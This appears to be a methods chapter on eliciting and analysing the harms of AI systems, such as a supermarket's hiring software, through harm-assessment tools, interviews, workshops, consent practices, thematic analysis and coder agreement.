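| AHA! (2023) | Five scenarios, with 4,113 completed vignettes | 98 online workers, who wrote harms, and 9 professionals, who reviewed them | Workers and a language model together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone |
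| Farsight (2024) | Four features built on language models, such as an email summariser | 42 people who build prototypes with such models | Users later named two or three more harms without help |
| RiskLens (2026) | 10,443 products and 2,034 incidents | 21 people familiar with AI | Users rated their own risk assessments higher afterwards |

AHA! builds a grid with a row for each stakeholder, such as a job applicant, and a column for each thing the AI system does wrong, such as rejecting a qualified person once or repeatedly. For every cell, the tool writes a vignette that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and breaks off after "you may be harmed because". Online workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then completed the sentence. Only 7% of the completions made no sense or described no harm. For the hiring scenario, the workers came up with an average of 11.1 kinds of harm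 per stakeholder, GPT-3 with 10.9, and the two combined with 13.6.

All nine professionals found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. One said that other applicants were "very easily forgotten about". But another thought that emotional harm came from the nature of hiring, not from the software. Asking what would happen without the system helps to separate the harms of hiring from those of the software, because most rejected applicants would be disappointed either way. The professionals also warned that such a tool can leave people reading through hundreds of harms instead of thinking them up. The grid also tends to miss the harm done by a system that works as intended, because it starts from errors.

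*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that appears while someone is writing instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about similar products that went wrong. It also uses a language model to generate possible uses, stakeholders and harms, which the user can edit.

Their test is the most informative of the three because it measured what people could do without the tool. Participants first listed harms of an email summariser on their own. They then used one of three aids on a different product, with 14 people per aid, and finally listed harms of an article summariser, again on their own. Those who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used a lighter version named 3.00 more. Those who had used a written guide, which combined a Microsoft procedure with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, named 0.14 fewer.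 Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some of them out.

Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. However, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, even though they had experience in responsible AI. The test therefore shows that people named more harms, but not whether the lists became better or worse.

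The newest tool, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), matches a planned product with past incidents. Its original version compares the wording of the descriptions and eight features, such as the type of technology, the setting and the intended users. For an email marketing product, it returned an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording returned one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

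GPT-4o picked the tool's choice over the simpler method's in 86% of 246 comparisons. But the tool had learned from relevance scores that GPT-4o also produced, so it may have done well partly because it had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons, which makes the result more credible, but the rater was one of the tool's developers.

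The 21 participants drew a diagram of their plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated their own revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including clarity and completeness. One said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling" and that the incidents made that judgment easier to defend. Nobody did the same exercise without the tool, so the improvement could also have come from spending another hour on the problem. No outsider judged the plans.

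Their objections were at least as useful as their ratings. They pointed out that an incident may not carry over to a country with different laws, or to a company that already has safeguards or consent. Tang and colleagues turned such remarks into 13 more features for the tool to compare. An interviewer who shows an incident to a store manager can ask directly what would have to be true for it to happen in the manager's shop.

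### Volunteered harms first, prompted harms afterwards

All three tools were made for people who develop or assess AI. Using the tools' output in interviews with people the system will affect can reveal harms that nobody would have mentioned, but it can also lead interviewees to repeat what the tools suggest instead of expressing their own concerns.

AHA! provides the clearest evidence that a question's wording can plant a harm in the answers, because the researchers changed only a few words. In some vignettes they replaced "you may be harmed because" with a phrase that named a harm, such as "you may experience financial strain because". For hiring and loans, people and GPT-3 described significantly more losses of money and opportunities when the harm was named. The vignettes described the same systems, so the increase reflects the wording rather than the risk.

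Without prompts, people may also miss harms, because those who don't know that hiring software can learn from old personnel records can't name the harms that result. Some professionals who tried AHA! wanted to use it at the start, for teams with no idea where to begin, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it mainly as a second check.

For interviews with affected people, the order matters even more, because a researcher can always add a prompt later but can't take one back. The supermarket could proceed like this:

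1. Read out the neutral description and ask the participant to explain the software in their own words. Correct any mistakes.
2. Ask what good or bad effects they expect, and keep asking "anything else?" until they have nothing to add.
3. Ask about misuse, failure, the software working as intended and the company not introducing it, without naming any harm.
4. Only then show a past incident, a story or a list of harms, and ask whether any of it could happen here.

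At each step, the interviewer records what the participant had seen or heard before naming a harm. The notes might look like this:

| Harm | Named by | Status | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire is too long to finish on a phone | Applicant | Volunteered | The description |
| Managers stop reading applications below the top ten | Store manager | Volunteered | The question about the software working as intended |
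| The software marks down people who took time off to care for relatives | Job-centre adviser | Prompted | An incident at another company |

The store manager's answer counts as volunteered because no list or example had mentioned that harm. But the question still directed the manager's attention, so the last column is needed.

Researchers studying several systems should ask the open questions about all of them before showing participants any list of harms. In the Farsight test, after getting help with one product, people named more harms for the next one on their own. Similarly, in the study by Kawakami and colleagues, a participant who saw the list of harms during one storyboard may have remembered it during the next. A harm suggested by the list could then look like the participant's own idea.

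People tend to volunteer harms that they have experienced, have read about or can easily picture, so volunteered harms are not automatically more important than those the interviewer suggests. But a record of who raised each harm affects how the team may describe its findings. "Nine applicants worried about career gaps" is a much stronger finding if all nine raised the subject themselves than if they nodded when the interviewer mentioned it.

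When a participant agrees that a harm suggested by the interviewer could happen, the interviewer can ask how it would come about. The job-centre adviser might say only that it sounds worrying, or she might recall a client who cared for his father for four years, left those years blank on his CV out of embarrassment, and never heard back from anyone. The interviewer's example prompted her to mention him, but the details come from her own work, and the supermarket can test its software with a CV like his.

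## Running the interviews and workshops

Now that the supermarket has a neutral description of its hiring software and an order in which to ask about harms, it has to decide who should be in the room. A cashier may tell a researcher that her manager fills vacancies with his friends' children, but she probably won't say so in front of him. But if researchers only meet people alone, participants can't correct or add to what others say.

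### Who should meet whom

| Format | What it brings out | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one interview | Personal experiences, criticism of colleagues or the employer, details of how a harm would come about | Harms that people think of only after hearing someone else, and arguments between groups |
| Workshop with one group | Shared experiences, and harms that one person's story brings to other people's minds | Private matters, and opinions that would be unpopular in the group |
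| Workshop with several groups | Conflicts of interest, and false beliefs that groups hold about each other | Criticism of anyone present who has power over the speaker |

A workshop with one group is most useful when its members share experiences that outsiders tend to miss. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop they held at EurIPS 2025, an AI research conference. Sixteen queer attendees, in groups of four, spent 90 minutes looking for harms in four kinds of AI system, one per group: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that shows advertising based on what users confide in it, software that removes sexually explicit images from social media, and the labelling of hateful content to train such software.

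The groups filled in worksheets that sorted harms into content (what a system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it enables), contact (the connections it makes or breaks) and contract (the terms on which people use it or work on it). They looked for each class of harm at five stages, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system. They had 30 minutes for the worksheets, then 10 minutes to prepare a summary for a discussion with everyone.

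The participants described effects that an engineer might not think of. For example, the group working on image removal said that queer creators start censoring themselves because they can't tell what the software will take down. The group working on the mental health chatbot thought its benefits might outweigh its harms where seeing a therapist would be unsafe.

All four groups traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the worksheets may have produced some of this agreement. The guiding questions asked who had decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the system included, so every group had a reason to look at those two steps. The groups also had to consider four classes of harm at five stages, which left 90 seconds for each of the 20 combinations.

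The workshop participants came from a single conference and had technical backgrounds, and the organisers didn't record their demographics. They judged types of system rather than particular products. Nobody audited the same systems without involving affected people, so we can't tell from the workshop whether a conventional audit would have missed these harms.

### Carrying arguments between groups

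Putting several groups in one workshop is riskier when some participants employ the others. For *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* (2022), Park, Ahn and colleagues recruited 24 employees, 6 employers, 11 personnel managers and 9 experts in AI or business to discuss software that assesses employees' work. They reduced the risk by letting participants choose between a one-to-one session and a group of three to five. Some participants asked not to sit with anyone from their own company.

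In every session, the moderator passed on what other groups had said. An employee could therefore answer a personnel manager's argument without facing the person who assesses her. The sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes and had four parts:

1. Participants described the AI that would suit their own group best. The moderator began with open questions, then showed four scenarios based partly on companies such as Amazon and IBM, and asked the same questions again.
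2. They defended their group's interests against demands from the other groups, then sorted the disagreements by topic.
3. They looked for compromises and set aside whatever they couldn't resolve.
4. They went back to an earlier part whenever they needed to.

Park and colleagues identified five tensions. One was a trade-off between productivity and inhumane treatment. The table shows the other four.

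| Topic | Employees | Employers and personnel managers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Wanted a fair process and credit for their work | Saw fairness as a means to the firm's success, not as a goal | Thought it too hard to measure to be the goal |
| Accuracy | Wanted it, but refused to be tracked for it | Were more open to monitoring, and worried about the time that improving accuracy would take | Warned that discriminatory data can make predictions more accurate |
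| Transparency | Wanted to know how the software works and who can change a decision | Feared that staff would game the software, complain more or leak secrets | Suggested partial disclosure and outside audits |
| Reasons for a result | Wanted them in detail, though harsh ones might hurt | Feared that staff would discover errors | Warned that the reasons show correlations, which may not be causes |

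People with power were surprisingly frank. One personnel manager said, "I haven't ever evaluated workers with the aim of fairness." Nine employers and personnel managers suggested using sensitive information to predict who would take time off or to choose people for promotion, and said most firms already considered it. They would probably have been more careful in front of their own staff.

When told that accuracy might require tracking, one employee said, "I would rather get an unobjective, inaccurate, bad, and unfair evaluation." But the same employee would accept a trial if the software used no sensitive or personal data and the personnel department made up for the software's mistakes. A researcher who stopped asking questions after the refusal would have missed these conditions, which are more useful to a designer than the refusal.

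This method depends heavily on the moderator, who chooses which arguments to pass on and can make them sound milder or harsher. The moderator also encouraged participants to reach a consensus, and a consensus can be wrong. For instance, participants agreed that the software should not use data such as gender or race. But Park and colleagues point to research showing that leaving these out can create other biases, because a person's college or home town may reveal much the same information. A team looking for harms should write down every objection before asking anyone to compromise.

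### Why workers keep quiet

Even with no manager in the room, workers may worry about who will hear what they said. Chowdhary and colleagues' focus groups on whether workers can meaningfully consent to wellbeing technology at work help to explain why. In August 2022 the researchers recruited 15 people from ten organisations, including managers, AI developers and people with experience in unions or patient advocacy. They held six sessions of about 90 minutes, one of them with a single participant because of late rescheduling.

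Participants discussed Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their wellbeing. Using it is voluntary, but managers encourage it. The researchers asked whether consent to such an app could meet five conditions taken from Planned Parenthood, an American sexual health organisation. Consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, meaning that agreeing to one thing does not imply agreeing to another.

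Many participants doubted that workers could consent freely. They thought workers might agree for fear of disappointing their manager, damaging the relationship or losing their job. One looked at an improved consent form and still felt that it assumed the worker would say yes. Another was less worried and thought a request would be fine if it went to all employees, but not if it singled someone out.

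The researchers also suggested that workers could discuss their concerns with their manager and one of the app's developers. One participant, a former union organiser, called this "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another would not raise certain concerns with a manager because doing so could reveal that the participant was autistic. A third expected that the people who felt least comfortable would stay away. An employer therefore learns very little from such a meeting if nobody objects.

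A cashier invited to a study by the personnel department may take the invitation for an instruction, or wonder who will see the list of people who declined. She may also assume that the people running the study report to that department, and give the researchers the answers she would give her manager.

The 15 participants were all white or Asian, highly educated and knowledgeable about software, privacy or AI, and most worked in technology. Cashiers and agency workers, who are often easier to replace, may find it even harder to refuse, but none took part, so the study doesn't show whether they do.

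### Consent to the study itself

The supermarket can apply the same five conditions to its own interviews.

| Condition | What the study should offer |
|---|---|
| Freely given | Refusing has no consequences, and no manager learns who took part |
| Reversible | Participants can stop at any time and withdraw statements until a fixed date |
| Informed | The form says who is paying for the study, who will read the transcripts and what the answers can still change |
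| Enthusiastic | Recruiters don't keep asking people who hesitate |
| Specific | Participants decide separately about the interview, the recording, the use of quotations and the sharing of transcripts |

Some of the participants thought people could consent to a technology without being enthusiastic about it. Interviewees don't need to be enthusiastic about a study either. A cashier may agree to an interview just for the money, and her answers may be as good as anyone's.

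To keep managers out of recruitment, the supermarket can ask a union or an outside research firm to invite everyone in a given job. Workers should take part in their own time and separately from supervisors, as they did at the African site in Bell's study. Even a shift leader who earns only slightly more than the cashiers should be in a separate session from them.

Participants should get at least their normal hourly wage, and the researchers should pay it directly so that it doesn't appear on a payslip. Park and colleagues paid $20 for up to two hours, while Chowdhary and colleagues paid $50 for about 90 minutes. A study that pays little is likely to attract mainly people who already care about the subject.

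Keeping participants anonymous takes more than deleting their names. A quotation attributed to "the night supervisor in the bakery" identifies the speaker to everyone in the shop. Park and colleagues didn't record where participants worked, removed company names from the transcripts and paraphrased passages that might look like whistleblowing. In a workshop, confidentiality also depends on the other participants. Chowdhary and colleagues asked people not to repeat what they heard about one another, but nobody can enforce such a request.

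The same team let participants have recorded material removed. Removal is easy while each transcript is a separate file but much harder once the researchers have combined passages from many people, so the form needs a deadline for removal requests. In a workshop, the researchers can delete a statement from the transcript, but the other participants have still heard it. People should know this before they choose a workshop over an interview.

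Companies that study their own systems sometimes ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, warns that these can deter people from reporting real risks even when the agreement allows it, because the legal language makes them fear a lawsuit or the loss of their payment. A participant who learns that a company's hiring software rejects disabled applicants should be free to tell a regulator, and the agreement should say so in one plain sentence.

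Readers often can't check whether a team took such precautions. McKee used a language model to examine papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected new data from people, about 26% reported an independent ethical review, 18% reported consent and 25% reported payment. Some of the other teams may have done these things without mentioning them.

### A question guide for one hour

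*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides separate interview questions for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and impacted communities. The questions are for outside specialists who assess how an organisation built an AI system and what resulted. Leaders, for example, explain which non-AI alternatives they considered. Deployers explain how they work out who benefits and who is harmed, and end users explain how they use the system's output to make a decision.

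The method has only three questions specifically for affected communities: how the system could affect them, what part they play in assessing its impact, and how they can give input. These questions are also the least tested. The team tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people for one to two hours each, but none of them came from an affected community. One end user of the housing tool found the questions so far from their usual way of thinking that they said, "I don't know if I was helpful". They also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

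The supermarket's guide therefore uses everyday words and starts with something the participant has done.

| Minutes | Part | What the interviewer says |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Consent | "You can skip any question. Until 30 June, you can ask us to delete anything you've said." |
| 5–12 | Experience | A question that depends on the role |
| 12–17 | Description | The neutral description, then "How would you explain this to a friend?" |
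| 17–30 | Expectations | "What do you think would happen if the company started using this?" Then "Anything else?" |
| 30–42 | Other situations | "What if someone misused it? What if it made mistakes? What if it did exactly what the company wants? What if the company never used it?" |
| 42–50 | Prompts | A past incident, then "Could this happen here? How?" |
| 50–57 | Changes | A question that depends on the role |
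| 57–60 | Close | "What should I have asked you?" Then how to withdraw a statement |

The wording varies in two places:

| Role | Experience | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | "Tell me about the last job you applied for. What happened after you sent the application?" | "What, if anything, would you change about applying this way?" |
| Store manager | "How did you decide whom to interview last time?" | "When would you ignore the ranking, and what would happen if you did?" |
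| Builder at the vendor | "How did you decide what makes a good applicant?" | "What could you still change before the launch, and how long would it take?" |
| Personnel director | "What problem did you want to solve, and what else did you consider?" | "What would make you switch the software off?" |

The personnel director's questions closely follow those Kim and colleagues ask leaders. The director and the builder can also answer as employees for part of the hour, as in the interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, if the notes show when they change roles.

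If an interview runs late, the interviewer should shorten the prompts and keep the full 13 minutes for open expectations. In a workshop, five people sharing those 13 minutes would have less than three minutes each, so a group needs a longer session or fewer questions.

### Repairing leading questions

Park and colleagues asked participants, "Would AI adoption in HRM [human resource management] make performance evaluations fairer?" The question names one effect, an improvement, and asks people to agree or disagree. Someone who says no might mean that evaluations would become less fair or that they wouldn't change. The researchers also asked about advantages and disadvantages, so this question probably did little damage. The supermarket could ask instead, "If software ranked the applicants, what would change about who gets an interview, if anything?" It could then ask, "Who would that be better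 or worse for?"

An interview question can also lead people to report concerns they don't have. The question "How worried are you that the software will treat you unfairly?" introduces a worry before the applicant has mentioned one, and an applicant who answers "a little" just to be polite would be counted as concerned. A better question is "What do you think happens to your application after you press send?" An applicant who fears that nobody will read it can say so, and the interviewer can then ask what that would mean for her.

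### When a language model asks the questions

A language model can also interview real people, rather than answer in their place like the stand-ins discussed earlier. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, tested this with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool built on Claude. The tool interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI at work: 1,000 from a wide range of occupations, 125 in creative jobs and 125 scientists. All came from crowdwork platforms, though each had another main job.

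Researchers gave the tool their goals and hypotheses. It drafted questions and a plan for the conversation, which the researchers edited. It then held text interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher used the tool to analyse the transcripts, and separate software grouped them by theme and counted how many people mentioned each.

The interviews total between 210 and 310 hours, far more than the roughly 33 hours that Kawakami and colleagues recorded. Participants also seemed to like the format, with 97.6% rating their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7 and 97% giving similar ratings for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. But people can enjoy a short conversation without revealing much, and the test included no human interviewers for comparison.

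Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a far larger round of interviews. (The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* dates the publication to March 2026.) During one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries talked to the tool in 70 languages about their hopes and fears for AI. Everyone got the same main questions, then follow-up questions based on their answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

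Many people began by talking about productivity, but in response to the tool's follow-up questions about what that would make possible for them, they described a better life outside work. One office worker in Colombia said that AI had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". A questionnaire with fixed answers would probably have recorded only the wish for productivity.

Anthropic invited only people with Claude accounts, and even 80,000 of them can't represent people who refuse to use AI or applicants whom someone else's AI has rejected. The interviews also covered AI in general, so they don't show how well a model would draw out the harms of a particular system.

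It is hard to judge how much people trust an AI interviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees knew an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers. In a survey Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A cashier may be similarly wary of her employer's chatbot, especially if it asks about her employer's software. But some people may find a machine easier to talk to. Several Claude users praised AI for not judging them, although they were describing its help with learning and had already chosen to use it.

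A 15-minute written interview also allows less depth than an hour of conversation, and the tool can't detect a pause in someone's speech or a glance towards the door. Anthropic published the transcripts of the 1,250 interviews, with the participants' consent. Staff criticising their own employer would have good reason to refuse, so a workplace study should ask for consent to publication separately.

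The supermarket could use a model to hold short interviews with several hundred applicants in their own languages, if an outside team runs the interviews and the supermarket never sees the transcripts. Applicants should be able to choose a human interviewer from the start. Researchers could then call applicants who agree to a longer conversation, beginning with those who described something nobody else had mentioned.

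## Turning transcripts into a list of harms

Forty one-hour interviews would leave the supermarket with several hundred pages of transcript, but the people who decide on its hiring software will want a list of harms they can read in ten minutes. Researchers usually produce this list by coding the transcripts and building themes, a method called thematic analysis. The hard part is shortening the transcripts without losing the details that explain how a harm would happen.

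### From passages to harms

The work has five steps:

1. Transcribe the recordings. Replace people's names, label each speaker and mark the point where the interviewer first showed a list or a past incident, so that volunteered and prompted harms stay separate.
2. Code the transcripts. Give every passage that bears on a harm a short label that makes sense on its own. One passage can have several codes.
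3. Compare passages that share a code. Merge codes that mean the same thing and split codes that cover two things.
4. Group the codes into themes.
5. Check the themes against the full transcripts, looking above all for passages that contradict them, and revise the themes or codes.

These three invented passages show what the second step produces:

| Speaker | Passage | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | "My sister tried another chain that has one of these. She'd been off three years with our dad. She got the no the same evening, so who read it? She doesn't bother with the online ones now." | Rejection after years of caring; reply too fast for anyone to have read the application; gives up applying |
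| Store manager | "I get forty applications and I've got half an hour. Give me a list and I'll ring the top five. I'm not going down to number thirty to see if the computer's wrong." | Interviews only the top of the list; no time to check the ranking |
| Builder | "It learns from who stayed a year. In the old data, people with long gaps left sooner, so a gap costs you points. We could take the gap out, but it'd still have the dates." | Career gaps lower the score; dates reveal the gap anyway |

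By comparing the passages, the team finds that the cashier and the builder are talking about the same thing. A search for the word "gap" would have missed the cashier, who only says that her sister had been "off". The manager doesn't mention carers, but he explains why nobody would notice if the software ranked them too low.

"Nobody looks far enough down the list to notice a mistake" is a better theme for the three passages than "fairness", because it is a claim that the team can check against the transcripts. "Fairness" only names a topic, without showing what the speakers have in common.

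In the fifth step, the team finds that the manager later said in his interview that he always rings anyone his staff recommend, so some people at the bottom of the list do get a call. The team changes the theme to "Nobody looks down the list unless someone puts in a word", which points to another harm, affecting applicants who know nobody in the shop.

Returning to the transcripts can improve the analysis, though researchers may be reluctant to do it. *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) describes how Joy analysed policy documents and interviews with 24 child protection social workers in New Zealand. After developing her first themes, she resisted recoding because it felt like going backwards. Her software had also locked her into a fixed hierarchy of codes. After a break, she started again by hand, dropped some codes that no longer mattered and produced a richer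 analysis.

The supermarket then needs a record for each harm:

| Harm | Who would suffer it | Cause | Conditions it needs | Who said it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers don't get interviews | Applicants who took years off to care for someone | The software gives people with career gaps a lower score | Managers ring only the top few | Cashier (the rejection), builder (the cause), manager (the condition) | Cashier and manager volunteered their parts; builder answered a prompt |
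| People stop applying | Applicants who get an instant rejection | They conclude that nobody read the application | The chain sends rejections automatically and without reasons | Cashier | Volunteered |
| Applicants without contacts can't get round a low score | People who know nobody in the shop | Managers make exceptions for people their staff recommend | Managers have no other reason to look down the list | The team, from a remark by the manager | Inferred |

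The team pieced together its description of the first harm from three interviews, so the record has to show who described which part. It should also note that the cashier was repeating her sister's account of another company's software. The columns for cause and conditions show where the supermarket could intervene. The vendor could change what the software learns from, or the supermarket could require managers to read a few applications from the bottom of every list.

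### Interpretation or agreement

Another analyst might have built a different theme from the same three passages, and researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. In *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke distinguish three schools of thematic analysis. They developed one of them, the reflexive school, and write about the other two as critics.

| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
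|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | The team fixes and defines them early | The team defines them early but can revise them | They can change until the end |
| Coders | Several, working independently on the same passages | Often several, each with some of the transcripts | Usually one |
| Agreement between coders | The team measures it | The team usually doesn't measure it | The analyst rejects it as a test of quality |
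| What the study can claim | Coders using these definitions label passages in much the same way | The team covered its chosen topics in a consistent way | The interpretation is well argued and fits the transcripts |

Braun and Clarke treat the analyst's own experience as the main tool of reflexive analysis. An analyst who has cared for a parent may see at once how the cashier's remark relates to career gaps. She should explain her perspective, but she needn't try to neutralise it. In their view, an analysis can be stronger or weaker, but not accurate or inaccurate.

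This makes it hard for a sceptical personnel director to tell an insightful reading from an eccentric one, so the analyst has to quote enough of the transcripts for the director to judge. The approach is also riskier when the analyst works for the company that wants to buy the software, because she then brings an interest in the result to her reading.

Measuring agreement between coders protects against eccentric readings, but two coders can make the same mistake. If both come from the personnel department, they may code the cashier's passage as "dissatisfied applicant" and miss what the cashier said about caring for someone. Some researchers prefer coders who know nothing about the subject, to keep the coding objective, but these coders might not recognise a career gap unless the speaker calls it one.

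Coders who use a codebook have to build it first. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) describes how four people built one for written comments about software flaws. Each read a sample and made up codes, and the group agreed on names for them. They divided up the comments and coded them, wrote definitions, checked one another's work and collected examples of where each code did and didn't apply. Then they went through the comments again.

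Studies often mix the schools. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of what cybersecurity staff think about the risks of language models, the researchers coded interviews in rounds of three or four, merged their codes after each round and resolved their disagreements. They reported no agreement score, citing Braun and Clarke's view that coding is interpretation. But Braun and Clarke consider a codebook incompatible with reflexive analysis. Leaving out the score is normal for codebook studies, but the researchers justified it with an argument from a different school.

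For a list of harms, it makes sense to measure agreement between coders on plain facts, such as whether a participant mentioned career gaps and whether the interviewer had raised them first. The themes are the team's interpretation, and the report should present them as interpretation.

### Calculating agreement

Cohen's kappa is the most common agreement score for two coders. Suppose both coders read the same 100 passages and decide whether the code "nobody reads the application" applies to each one.

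| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 4 | 4 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 88 |

They agree on 92 passages, so the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is 0.92. That sounds excellent, but most passages are about something else, and two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by luck. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, kappa estimates this luck from how often each coder used each answer. Here each coder said "yes" 8 times and "no" 92 times. If they had spread these answers at random, the expected agreement, *P*ₑ, would be:

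*P*ₑ = (0.08 × 0.08) + (0.92 × 0.92) = 0.8528

Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the coders achieved:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) ≈ 0.46

On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, reproduced in *Exploring the potential of large language models in nutrition behavior prediction*, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. If each coder had used the code for 50 passages and they had still disagreed on eight, kappa would have been 0.84. The score would have moved from "moderate" to "almost perfect" because the code was more common.

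Codes for rare harms therefore tend to get low agreement scores even when the coders are careful, and a team shouldn't drop a code for that reason alone. The team will learn more from reading the eight passages on which the coders disagreed. One coder may have taken a rejection on the same evening as a sign that nobody read the application, while the other applied the code only if the speaker said so.

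### ECHO and the ethical matrix

A study can avoid coding by having participants choose harms from a list. Tantalaki and colleagues did this to test ECHO, and arranged the answers in an ethical matrix, a type of table originally used to assess biotechnology in food production. Like the grid in AHA!, the matrix has stakeholders in the rows and a system's faults in the columns. Each cell lists the harms that could follow.

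Their columns were five kinds of bias:

- **Representation:** the training data leave out part of the population.
- **Measurement:** the system relies on a poor substitute for what it should measure.
- **Algorithmic:** the model is too simple, for example because it judges the risk of a pregnancy mainly by the mother's age.
- **Evaluation:** the developers tested the system on too narrow a group, such as the staff of one city office.
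- **Deployment:** an organisation uses the system for something it wasn't designed to do. In one vignette, a chatbot meant to assist therapists decides alone who gets therapy.

The researchers combined each of the five biases with four stakeholders in each of two settings, hiring and disease diagnosis, to make 40 vignettes. GPT-4 drafted the vignettes and the initial lists of stakeholders. The participants were 251 students from two European universities, mostly in computer science and aged 18 to 25. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list. The list was based on the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues but left out its social-system harms.

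The 251 students judged two vignettes each, which gave 502 judgments. Students who judged a vignette as a patient or applicant also answered a question about harm to marginalised patients or applicants as a group, so only 30 separate vignettes were needed. The published cells therefore contain 14 to 19 answers each, rather than the 12 to 13 they would have had if each cell had its own vignette. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 answer every question and counted its answers with the students'.

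This is part of the matrix for hiring:

| Stakeholder | Representation bias | Evaluation bias | Deployment bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Lost opportunities (11 of 19) | Lost opportunities (13 of 18) | Lost opportunities (8 of 18), lost service or benefit (7 of 18) |
| Marginalised applicants as a group | Stereotyping (9 of 19) | Treating social categories as fixed (10 of 18), demeaning the group (9 of 18) | Demeaning the group, stereotyping, erasure (6 of 18 each) |
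| Developer | Lost opportunities, alienation, lower wellbeing (7 of 17 each) | More work (8 of 17) | Loss of control (9 of 16) |
| Company | Lost opportunities (13 of 19) | Lost opportunities (11 of 18) | Lost opportunities (9 of 17) |

Each cell lists the harms that appear in at least half of the answers. If no harm does, the cell lists the most frequent one and any others within five percentage points of it.

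The 50% rule can remove a harm that many people identified. When students considered a healthcare institution misusing a system, 7 of 14 answers included more work, so the matrix lists it. Financial loss and loss of control were each included in 6 answers, so the matrix omits both. One more answer would have been enough to list either harm, and one of the 14 answers may well have come from ChatGPT-4.

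The limit of two choices makes this worse. A student who saw three harms had to leave one out, so a missing vote doesn't mean the student thought the harm impossible. The limit also means that no more than four harms can reach 50% in any cell, however many the system might cause.

A minority answer can also be a mistake. Tantalaki and colleagues report that some students chose technology-facilitated violence for vignettes that contained no violence, probably because they had misunderstood the term. The researchers also published the full counts, which are a better starting point for finding rare harms. A further statistical analysis restored some less frequent harms to the matrix, such as the erasure of marginalised applicants (7 of 19), although only one of its eight main tests gave strong evidence.

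A larger problem is that the students answered on behalf of patients, applicants, developers and firms. Many of them have probably applied for jobs, and the computer scientists may become developers, but few are likely to have run a hospital. For four of the five biases, the harm they most often chose for the healthcare institution was diminished health and wellbeing, which an institution can't literally suffer. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this as damage to the institution's reputation, but the students may have been thinking of the patients.

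All the harms in the matrix were prompted, and some of the vignettes nearly stated the answer. The one on representation bias in hiring ends with the system often rejecting qualified applicants from certain backgrounds, so it is not surprising that most students chose lost opportunities for the applicant.

The supermarket could still use the format for its interviews. It could put the causes of harm in the columns, including the software working exactly as the company wants, and list every harm in the cells with its source and status. Empty cells would show the team where to ask more questions, since a stakeholder with no listed harms might still be harmed.

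### Why mentions don't measure severity or likelihood

Ranking harms by the number of mentions can put a severe harm near the bottom of the list. Suppose 12 applicants complain about the length of the questionnaire, and one blind applicant says her screen reader can't operate the questionnaire's sliders. The 12 would each lose a few minutes, but she couldn't apply at all.

The number of mentions also depends on whom the team invited and which answers the interviewer followed up. If the team had interviewed six blind applicants, the sliders might have come up six times without being any more harmful. The number doesn't measure how likely a harm is either, only how many interviewees expect it.

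Braun and Clarke advise against counting in reflexive analysis because a few people may say something crucial while many say things irrelevant to the research question. They add that interviewers rarely ask everyone the same questions, so the counts aren't comparable. Even so, the supermarket's report should probably include counts, because a reader needs to know whether one applicant or nine raised a concern. A separate column for severity should state what the person would lose and whether the company could put it right afterwards. The likelihood column can stay blank until someone has tested the software.

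Combining the groups' answers can also hide differences between them. Imagine that 9 of 10 applicants expect nobody to read low-ranked applications, but only 2 of 10 store managers agree. The combined figure is 11 of 20, or 55%, which describes neither group. If the team had interviewed 20 managers and four had agreed, the combined figure would be 13 of 30, or 43%. If the team listed only harms that at least 50% of participants expected, this one would drop off the list because the team had interviewed more managers.

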